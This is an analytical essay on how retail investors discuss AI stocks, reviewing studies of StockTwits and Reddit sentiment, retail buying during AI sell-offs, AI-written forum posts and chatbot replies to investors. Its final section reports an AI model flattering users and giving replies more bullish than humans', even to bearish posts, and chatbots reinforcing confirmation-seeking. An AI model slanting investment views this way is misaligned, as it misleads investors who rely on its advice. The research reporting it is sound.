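*Wisdom or Whims?* (Chen, Peng and Zhou, 2024) comes closer to measuring the quality of reasoning. It covers 96 million StockTwits messages about 7,834 companies, written by about 840,000 users between January 2010 and June 2023. GPT-4 classified 20,000 messages by the kind of argument they used, and a smaller model trained on those examples classified the rest.

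Only 31 percent of messages mentioned any investment strategy. The others were mostly memes, slogans or remarks without an argument. Among messages with a strategy, 44 percent discussed fundamentals such as earnings, products or debts. Just under 30 percent discussed technical signals (patterns in past prices and trading), and a similar share used another approach, such as betting on a merger.

For each company and day, sentiment in each group is

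sentiment = (bullish − bearish) / (bullish + bearish)

so 60 bullish messages and 20 bearish ones give 0.5. The researchers then compared sentiment with the next day's return, allowing for the company's size, recent returns, news coverage and other characteristics.

Shares with the most bullish fundamental sentiment returned 2.6 basis points more the next day than shares with the most bearish. For technical sentiment, the most bullish shares returned 3.2 basis points less than the most bearish, a difference of $3.20 on a $10,000 investment. The advantage of fundamental sentiment did not reverse over the following weeks, which suggests that these users knew something about the companies and were not just pushing up the price for a day.

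A portfolio that bet against technical sentiment every day gained about 0.04 percent a day, or 10 percent a year, and one that followed fundamental sentiment gained 0.03 percent a day. These figures leave out trading costs. If adjusting positions in thousands of companies cost 0.05 percent a day, both portfolios would lose money, so the result is more useful as evidence about reasoning than as a trading strategy.

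Messages about the next day predicted returns in the wrong direction whatever the investor's strategy, and messages about the long term did better. Technical sentiment was more informative when more of the messages came from self-described professionals. Their share made little difference for messages about fundamentals, so amateurs who read company accounts may do about as well as professionals.

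What retail investors write matters because it seems to reflect how they trade. Chen and colleagues could not match messages to brokerage accounts, but bullish sentiment of every kind coincided with more buying by retail investors on the same trading day. Technical sentiment also had the strongest link with herding on Robinhood, a trading app popular with young investors, where many users sometimes bought the same share at once.

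The best discussion of AI shares is plausibly the kind that talks about earnings, but the sample ends seven months after the release of ChatGPT, so hardly any of it comes from the AI boom. The classification also depends on the kind of argument, not on whether it is true, so a message that wildly overstates what AI will do for a company's revenue still counts as fundamental.

Users discuss fundamentals more when a company is in the news, so they may discuss them often for AI companies, which are in the news constantly. But in the six months after the GameStop episode, messages of all kinds became less informative, and technical ones most of all. The researchers attribute this to an influx of inexperienced investors. If the AI boom attracted similar newcomers, it may also have made messages less informative.

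### A count of praise for AI companies

Only one widely reported count focuses on AI shares. The Cryptonomist's *Reddit AI stock sentiment splits as Amazon beats Nvidia on favorability* reports that MarketWise, a company that sells investment research, examined 113,148 posts and comments about nine companies in the five forums listed earlier. The monthly number of posts and comments grew nearly 21-fold between January 2022 and February 2026, peaking in November 2025. Overall, 61 percent of the discussion was positive. Amazon had the highest positive share, at 71.6 percent, and Oracle the highest negative share, at 28.8 percent.

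MarketWise measured sentiment with VADER, a program that looks up each word's score in a list. It adjusts for some features of the sentence, such as "not" before a word, but it does not account for what the writer has bet on. The emotional words in "Great day, my Oracle puts finally won" are all positive, although its author profits when Oracle falls. "Nvidia is killing it" praises the company, but "killing" counts as a very negative word. Wagner and Metzler abandoned a more sophisticated program trained on financial news because it could not handle Reddit's slang and irony.

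MarketWise's sample also presumably covers only a fraction of the discussion. Nvidia had the most mentions, at 25,368, which is about 17 a day across forums with a combined total of nearly 38 million memberships. The true number must be far higher, so the growth figure depends on how MarketWise obtained its sample. The sample may also include posts that mention Amazon but have nothing to do with AI.

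Oracle's last place is the most interesting result, because the company's borrowing for data centres later became one of the main worries of the 2026 sell-off. Investors on Reddit may have noticed the danger early, but they could have read about Oracle's debts in the news, and lenders were already charging more to insure those debts by March 2026. Oracle could also have come last for some other reason, since the comparison covers nine companies and uses an unreliable measure.

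### Whether the claims are true

Measures of mood don't show whether what people write about AI is correct. *Analyzing User Perceptions of Large Language Models (LLMs) on Reddit* (2025) sorted discussions of ChatGPT and DeepSeek into seven topics under three themes: how companies build the models, how people use them, and legal and ethical concerns such as copyright. The study covered Reddit users in general, without singling out investors, and did not check their claims.

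*Group dynamics of engagement with AI topics on Bluesky* (2026) tracked Bluesky posts containing the word "deepseek". People in machine learning noticed DeepSeek's R1 model immediately, while the wider public's interest peaked a week later, around the day Nvidia fell 17 percent. Investors who followed AI researchers could have heard about the model several days before it affected share prices. Because the study counted keywords, it cannot show whether any of those researchers expected Nvidia to fall.

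None of these studies labels individual claims about AI as true or false. A future study could do so, since the archive that Wagner and Metzler used is public. Researchers could draw posts at random from days when AI moved the market and check the claims in them against what was known at the time.

Researchers could assess the quality of the discussion by sampling retail investors' posts from three dates. They could count how many people who quoted DeepSeek's training cost on 27 January 2025 knew what it left out. They could check how many people took the Citrini essay for a forecast on 23 February 2026, although its preface says it is not one. They could also see whether people distinguished a cut in chip spending from a danger to human life on 14 September 2026, when AI executives' call for a slowdown pushed down chip shares. The sample would have to be random, because journalists usually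 quote the funniest or angriest threads.

When the Nasdaq Composite fell 5.5 percent on 5 November 2026, for example, 24/7 Wall St.'s *Retail just had its biggest single-day stock dump since the COVID crash* (2026) highlighted an r/wallstreetbets post that celebrated retail investors for selling before the professionals could. The post had 557 upvotes, and the most popular reply was "why would you all do this to me". The site took the reply as a sign that coordinated selling had surprised many readers. One joke is weak evidence for that, and many people can sell on the same day without coordinating.

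The trading was also less one-sided than the post implied. Individual investors bought more than $100 million of shares in the last ten minutes of the day, which sharply reduced their net selling, according to International Business Times' *Retail Investors Dumped Stocks As Wall Street Crashed* (2026). The earlier figures therefore overstated their net selling for the day.

### What they bought when AI shares fell

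Records of purchases are more reliable than posts about them. On 27 January 2025, while institutions were selling, retail investors bought $562.2 million more of Nvidia's shares than they sold, the most since records began in 2014, according to Reuters' *Retail investors bought record amount of Nvidia stock in DeepSeek rout* (2025).

Axios' *How retail traders won the Nvidia rout on Monday* (2025) reported that Nvidia's shares closed on Tuesday 6.5 percent above Monday's average price, a paper gain of roughly $37 million on retail traders' net purchases. Axios concluded that retail traders had outsmarted the professionals. But the market strategist Steve Sosnick worried that small traders were starting to feel invulnerable, because buying after falls had worked so well for years.

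The buyers were right about Nvidia, whose sales kept growing. Some may have reasoned that cheaper AI would increase its use, and others may have bought only because the share price had dropped. Both groups would have placed the same orders, so the purchases pass the test of returns but provide no evidence on the other four tests.

Retail investors did the same in November 2026, when the bad news was different. They bought a net $1.86 billion of Nvidia in the five trading days to 12 November, while its shares fell 8.6 percent, according to EconoTimes' *Retail Investors Net Bought $1.86 Billion in Nvidia Over Five Sessions* (2026). That was about a third of their net share purchases that week.

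On the last of those days, Jensen Huang resigned as chief executive. In an interview for *Retail buyers limit Nvidia stock rout* (Randewich and Mikolajczak, 2026), the strategist Mark Hackett said of buying after falls, "Every time it works, it gets further reinforced." The worry in January 2025 was a cheap competitor, and in November 2026 it was debt, Nvidia's management and local opposition to data centres. Retail investors bought heavily both times, which suggests that many of them follow a rule of buying after falls and pay less attention to the reasons for a fall.

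The rule did not work as quickly the second time. Nvidia fell 14 percent on 20 November, which would have cost people still holding those $1.86 billion of shares about $260 million. As of early December, it was too soon to say whether they would be right.

Robinhood's figures for that week show how fast retail investors can change direction. Kawa, who writes for a news site that Robinhood owns, reports that Thursday 19 November was the app's second-largest day of net buying ever, and that on Friday its users' net sales of shares in individual companies were larger than on any other day of 2026. Yet they kept buying Nvidia, and their net purchases of it over 17 trading days were more than twice those of any earlier period of that length.

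Anthropic's shares began trading that Thursday, which probably explains much of the buying. This fits with a notice in Kawa's article that the site may not write about a company for some time after Robinhood has helped sell its shares. If this explanation is correct, we can learn as little from these purchases about the buyers' view of Anthropic's warnings as we could from the share sale itself.

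Investors who sold on Friday sold at a bad time, because two weeks later the Nasdaq Composite was about 7 percent higher, even after another fall. This fits the ECB finding that retail investors' mood is most closely tied to prices during a decline, when fear and selling can reinforce each other.

### Where catastrophe is an investment question

A typical question on r/wallstreetbets is what Nvidia's stock will do this week. Discussions of AI and money are very different on LessWrong, a forum about reasoning and AI, and on the EA Forum, which serves the effective altruism movement. People there have asked whether low interest rates mean that investors don't expect human extinction, and whether anyone who does expect it can make money from that belief.

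Some of these discussions do well on the first three tests of quality. In the exchange about what OpenAI was worth to Microsoft, for example, the reader set out the calculation clearly enough for Halperin to find the error. They were discussing how a model's success turns into a company's earnings, a step that is easy to skip.

One good exchange on these forums, like one bad joke on Reddit, is too small a sample to show how good the discussion is. The forums attract people who already think a lot about AI risk, so members may examine extinction carefully and still share mistakes about how likely it is. The forums are also much smaller than r/wallstreetbets, and their members' trades are unlikely to move prices.

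Returns can test the commercial part of an argument about AI, but they are a poor test of what retail investors say about catastrophe, since a correct prediction of extinction would never pay out. For example, Matthew Barnett advised investors in October 2023 to prefer chip makers. Nvidia was then worth about $1 trillion, and Kawa still called it a three-trillion-dollar company after the November sell-off. Investors who took Barnett's advice did very well, whether or not they thought AI would probably cause human extinction.

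## How AI-written posts change investor forums

A post about Nvidia is evidence of what a retail investor thinks only if a retail investor wrote it. Since ChatGPT's release, anyone has been able to ask an AI model to write their posts, so AI now writes some of the discussion of AI on investor forums. *AI, Opinion Ecosystems, and Finance* (Hirshleifer, Peng and colleagues, 2025) estimates how much, using articles and messages about American listed companies on Seeking Alpha and r/wallstreetbets from June 2022 to December 2024. It also compares what happened around AI-written and human-written text.

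### Detecting AI text

The researchers calculated each text's AI probability with GPTZero, a commercial program that examines, among other things, how predictable a text's wording is. GPTZero gives each text three probabilities that add up to 1: that AI wrote it, that a person wrote it, and that it is a mixture. The researchers added the first and third, so a text with probabilities of 0.58 for AI, 0.40 for a person and 0.02 for a mixture has an AI probability of 0.60.

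The test of GPTZero used 2,000 articles and messages from before ChatGPT and 17,124 imitations that three AI models had written from newspaper stories. GPTZero classified 98 percent correctly, but a program that labeled everything AI would have scored about 90 percent, because about 90 percent of the test set was AI text. The remaining 2 percent is about 380 errors. If all of them were human texts, GPTZero misclassified nearly a fifth of the human texts. Better evidence that it rarely mistakes human posts for AI is that its average AI probability on both forums was close to zero just before ChatGPT came out.

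When AI text is rare, even a detector with a low error rate can flag a large share of human messages among its results. Suppose 30 of 1,000 messages are AI-written, and GPTZero catches 95 percent of those but also flags 1 percent of the human ones. It would flag about 29 AI messages and 10 human ones, so people wrote about a quarter of the flagged messages.

Most r/wallstreetbets messages are too short to test. Only about 9 percent of the 970,000 messages had more than 50 words, the researchers' minimum, and of these they kept the 64,848 that were about a single company. Half of the remaining messages had fewer than 80 words, while the typical Seeking Alpha article had about 1,300.

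Readers may find it hard to identify AI-written posts more accurately than the detection program GPTZero. It estimated a 97 percent probability that AI alone had written a June 2024 post recommending the copper producer Freeport-McMoRan, partly because AI companies would need its copper. It gave an even higher probability for a post full of forum slang that compared Nike's upcoming results to a dumpster fire. Nobody has confirmed who wrote either post, but AI models can imitate slang.

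### The two forums compared

The average probability that a post was AI-written peaked at 13.7 percent on Seeking Alpha in late 2023. On r/wallstreetbets, it rose more slowly and reached 7.1 percent at the end of 2024.

| | Seeking Alpha | r/wallstreetbets |
|---|---|---|
| AI probability when the author is new to the company | 22 percent higher | No clear difference |
| AI probability after heavy retail buying | No clear difference | 44 to 55 percent higher |
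| Disagreement in comments on AI text | 10 percent lower | No clear difference |
| How closely comments follow the tone of AI text | No clear difference | Two to three times as closely |
| Trading volume in the week after AI text | No clear difference | Higher |
| Volatility in the week after AI text | No clear difference | Slightly higher |
| Odds of a lottery-like jump in the week after AI text | 29 percent lower | 44 percent higher |

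On Seeking Alpha, authors seem to use AI when research is difficult. They used it more for companies they had not covered in the past six months, and for those with less news and fewer professional analysts. On r/wallstreetbets, AI text appeared after three days in which a share had ranked in the top tenth for net buying by retail investors. Hirshleifer and colleagues suggest that users there want AI to make their posts more persuasive.

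A lottery-like jump is a daily return that is the share's highest in about a month and large compared with other shares' recent highs. If the usual chance of one within a week is 5 percent, a 44 percent increase in the odds raises it to about 7 percent. On Seeking Alpha, the odds were lower by about the same amount after AI and human articles, so that result has little to do with AI.

When Seeking Alpha articles were one standard deviation more bullish, the return over the next five trading days was 15 basis points lower for human articles and 20 basis points higher for AI articles. The researchers report that highly bullish AI articles preceded a return of 35 basis points over the next week, but that figure is the difference between the two estimates.

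AI articles with an average tone preceded returns about 33 basis points lower than similar human articles did, although this estimate is imprecise. The figures imply that returns were almost the same after an unusually bullish AI article as after an equally bullish human one. After an AI article one standard deviation more bearish than average, however, the return was about 68 basis points lower than after an equally bearish human one. The AI articles' pessimism therefore seems to have been more informative than their optimism.

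Returns did not reverse in the second week, which suggests that the articles contained real information rather than just moving the price for a few days. Retail investors' purchases also predicted returns better on days with an AI article. On r/wallstreetbets, the tone of AI text did not predict returns.

### Why AI may not be the cause

All these results are associations, because people choose when to use AI. If retail investors rush into a small company's shares, for example, their excitement could make a sharp jump more likely and also lead someone to ask a chatbot for a rousing post. The jump would then follow the AI post even if nobody had read it. When estimating the odds of a jump, the researchers controlled for the company's size, recent news, past returns and past volatility, but not for recent retail buying, which predicts AI posts.

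On Seeking Alpha, the AI probability was 2.3 percentage points higher for unfamiliar companies, but most of that gap came from differences between authors. When the researchers compared each author's articles only with one another, the gap fell to 0.6 points. On r/wallstreetbets, the link with retail buying remained after the same check.

GPTZero's mistakes could also produce a false association between AI text and price jumps. It flagged one post that urged people to buy Intel shares, citing a "promotional tone" and a "speculative focus" among its reasons. If it tends to mistake excited human sales talk for AI text, and such talk often comes before price jumps, AI text will seem to precede jumps even where no AI was involved.

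The estimate of 44 percent is also imprecise, because it is based on only about 1,200 cases of an AI message about a company appearing on a given day. The odds of a jump were about 15 percent higher after human messages, an increase that could easily be due to chance. The gap between the two estimates could also be due to chance, so the evidence that AI messages differ from human ones is weaker than the evidence that jumps follow AI messages.

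Seeking Alpha's editors could explain the contrast between the forums, but so could other differences. The site has more than 60 editors, who review every article before publication, whereas r/wallstreetbets posts appear immediately and moderators mostly remove spam and abuse. Seeking Alpha also pays its authors, makes them disclose their holdings and allows each only one account. Its readers are older and richer, and its articles cover smaller companies.

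### What happened when editors banned AI

In late 2023 Seeking Alpha began to treat AI writing as plagiarism. This change is better evidence about editing, because r/wallstreetbets did not make it. The average AI probability that GPTZero assigned to writing on Seeking Alpha fell to about 3 percent by the following spring, while the average for r/wallstreetbets kept rising. The ban evidently reduced the AI text that GPTZero could detect, though some authors may have learned to disguise it.

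It is less clear whether the ban improved the discussion. Harvard Business School AI Institute's *The AI Content Problem* summarises a study by Mark Bradshaw and three colleagues of about 76,000 Seeking Alpha articles. Trading volume rose 15.6 percent in the ten minutes after a human article but 8 percent after an AI one. AI articles also received fewer comments and were less likely to become editors' picks. AI articles by authors with at least 18 months on the site drew stronger reactions than those by newcomers.

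But authors who adopted AI published 33 percent more articles, many of them about small companies that nobody else was covering. The share of companies with any coverage rose from about 40 to 47 percent at the height of AI use, and shares became 5 to 6 percent easier to trade. These benefits are much smaller for a company like Nvidia, which already has plenty of coverage. A ban removes dull articles, but some of them may be the only ones about a company.

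Bradshaw and colleagues call AI articles less informative, while Hirshleifer and colleagues find that their tone predicts returns. Both can be right, because the first study measured investors' reactions within minutes and the second measured price changes over the following week. If investors pay little attention to an AI article that contains useful information, the price will move later.

### Measuring the mood of a partly automated forum

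AI text affects measures of sentiment because it tends to be more positive than human text on both forums. The effect is larger for original posts than for comments. Among r/wallstreetbets posts long enough to test, the average AI probability was 12.5 percent, compared with 3.6 percent for posts and comments together. Wagner and Metzler's ECB study of Reddit used only the text of posts, which are more likely than comments to be written by AI.

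If AI writes one in eight posts on a forum, the distortion in sentiment is probably modest. Suppose 55 percent of human posts and 75 percent of AI posts are positive. Then 57.5 percent of all posts would be positive, compared with 65 percent if AI wrote half of them.

Wagner and Metzler also compared each day with the previous year, so a slow rise in AI writing would mostly cancel out, but bursts of AI posts after heavy retail buying would not. These bursts could make a forum seem more enthusiastic just when prices are already rising, and a researcher could mistake one person with a chatbot and several accounts for many separate investors.

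A harder problem is judging what investors understand. A post that correctly explained DeepSeek's training costs used to show that its author had read about them, but now a chatbot may have written it. Someone can ask a model to list the risks of owning Oracle shares and post a careful account of the company's debts without having thought about them.

These measurements end in December 2024, when AI writing on r/wallstreetbets was still increasing, so they are a poor guide to how much of the discussion AI wrote during the sell-offs of 2026. In the February 2026 version of their study, Hirshleifer, Peng and colleagues (2026) report the same contrast between the forums and add that AI-assisted text tends to be analytical on Seeking Alpha and emotional on r/wallstreetbets. Around May 2025, Seeking Alpha began offering subscribers AI-written company reports, although it had banned its authors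 from using AI.

### How an AI model replies to investors

*Do AI Assistants Reinforce Investor Beliefs?* (Balasubramaniam, Sabat and Ray, 2025) compares an AI model's replies with people's original replies to 15,206 r/wallstreetbets posts from 2013 to 2022 that argued for or against a particular share. The model replied to every post, so the experiment avoids the problem of people choosing when to use AI.

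To measure tone, they showed a language model the post together with a reply and asked whether the share was more likely to rise or fall in the short run. They did not ask for a written answer. They used the scores the model gave to the two possible answers:

p = e^(score for up) / (e^(score for up) + e^(score for down))

If the score for "up" is 2 points higher, p is 0.88. The gap between AI and human replies is then

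gap = p(post + AI reply) − average p(post + human reply)

The posts alone had an average p of 0.63. The average rose to 0.66 when the AI reply was added and fell to 0.40 when a human reply was added instead, a difference of 0.26 between the two types of reply.

Chatbots are known to flatter their users, which would explain optimistic replies to optimistic posts. But the AI model was also more bullish than people when it replied to bearish posts, by about 0.13. Balasubramaniam and colleagues describe how this could happen with a simple formula:

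reply = ((1 − τ) × p₀ + τ × r − γ/2) / (1 − γ)

Here r is how bullish the post is, on a scale from 0 to 1, p₀ is the model's default view, τ is the weight given to the user's view, and γ is how strongly the model favors definite statements. Suppose p₀ is 0.7, τ is 0.5 and γ is 0.2. A bearish post of 0.3 gets a neutral reply of 0.5, and a bullish post of 0.8 gets a slightly more bullish reply of 0.81. A model that only agreed with its users would have made the bearish post more bearish.

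Telling the model that it was a professional investor reduced the gap by only 14 percent. The same model gave less bullish replies without the extra training that turns a text predictor into an assistant. This suggests that training a model to be helpful also makes its replies more optimistic about shares.

The size of the gap depends heavily on which model does the scoring. The main results use the same model to write and score the replies. When the untrained version scored them instead, human replies also made the posts look more bullish, and the gap shrank to 0.11. Human replies on r/wallstreetbets are also often jokes or insults, which a language model may score as pessimism about the share.

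Mistral-7B-Instruct, the model used in the experiment, is a small model from 2023, and chatbots in late 2026 are far more capable. OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini was also more bullish than people in a check on 2,000 posts, but it scored its own replies and is also old. Newer models could be more balanced or more persuasive. Most of the posts date from before ChatGPT, so the experiment cannot show how AI models respond to worries about AI.

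No investor saw the AI replies, so the experiment does not show whether they change anyone's mind. *The Double-Edged Mind*, a working paper from the Frankfurt research institute SAFE, comes closer to testing this. In an online experiment with 374 people, those who could consult a chatbot were more likely to enter the stock market and stay invested. The paper also reports that chatbots made people more likely to look for confirmation of what they already believed.

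In a survey of 2,175 retail investors, Blankespoor, Croom and Grant (2024) found that nearly half already used generative AI, mainly to gather and interpret financial information. If an investor asked a chatbot about Nvidia and then posted the conclusion in their own words, GPTZero would not detect the chatbot's influence, because a person wrote the post. But if a thousand people consult the same few chatbots, their posts contain far fewer than a thousand independent opinions.
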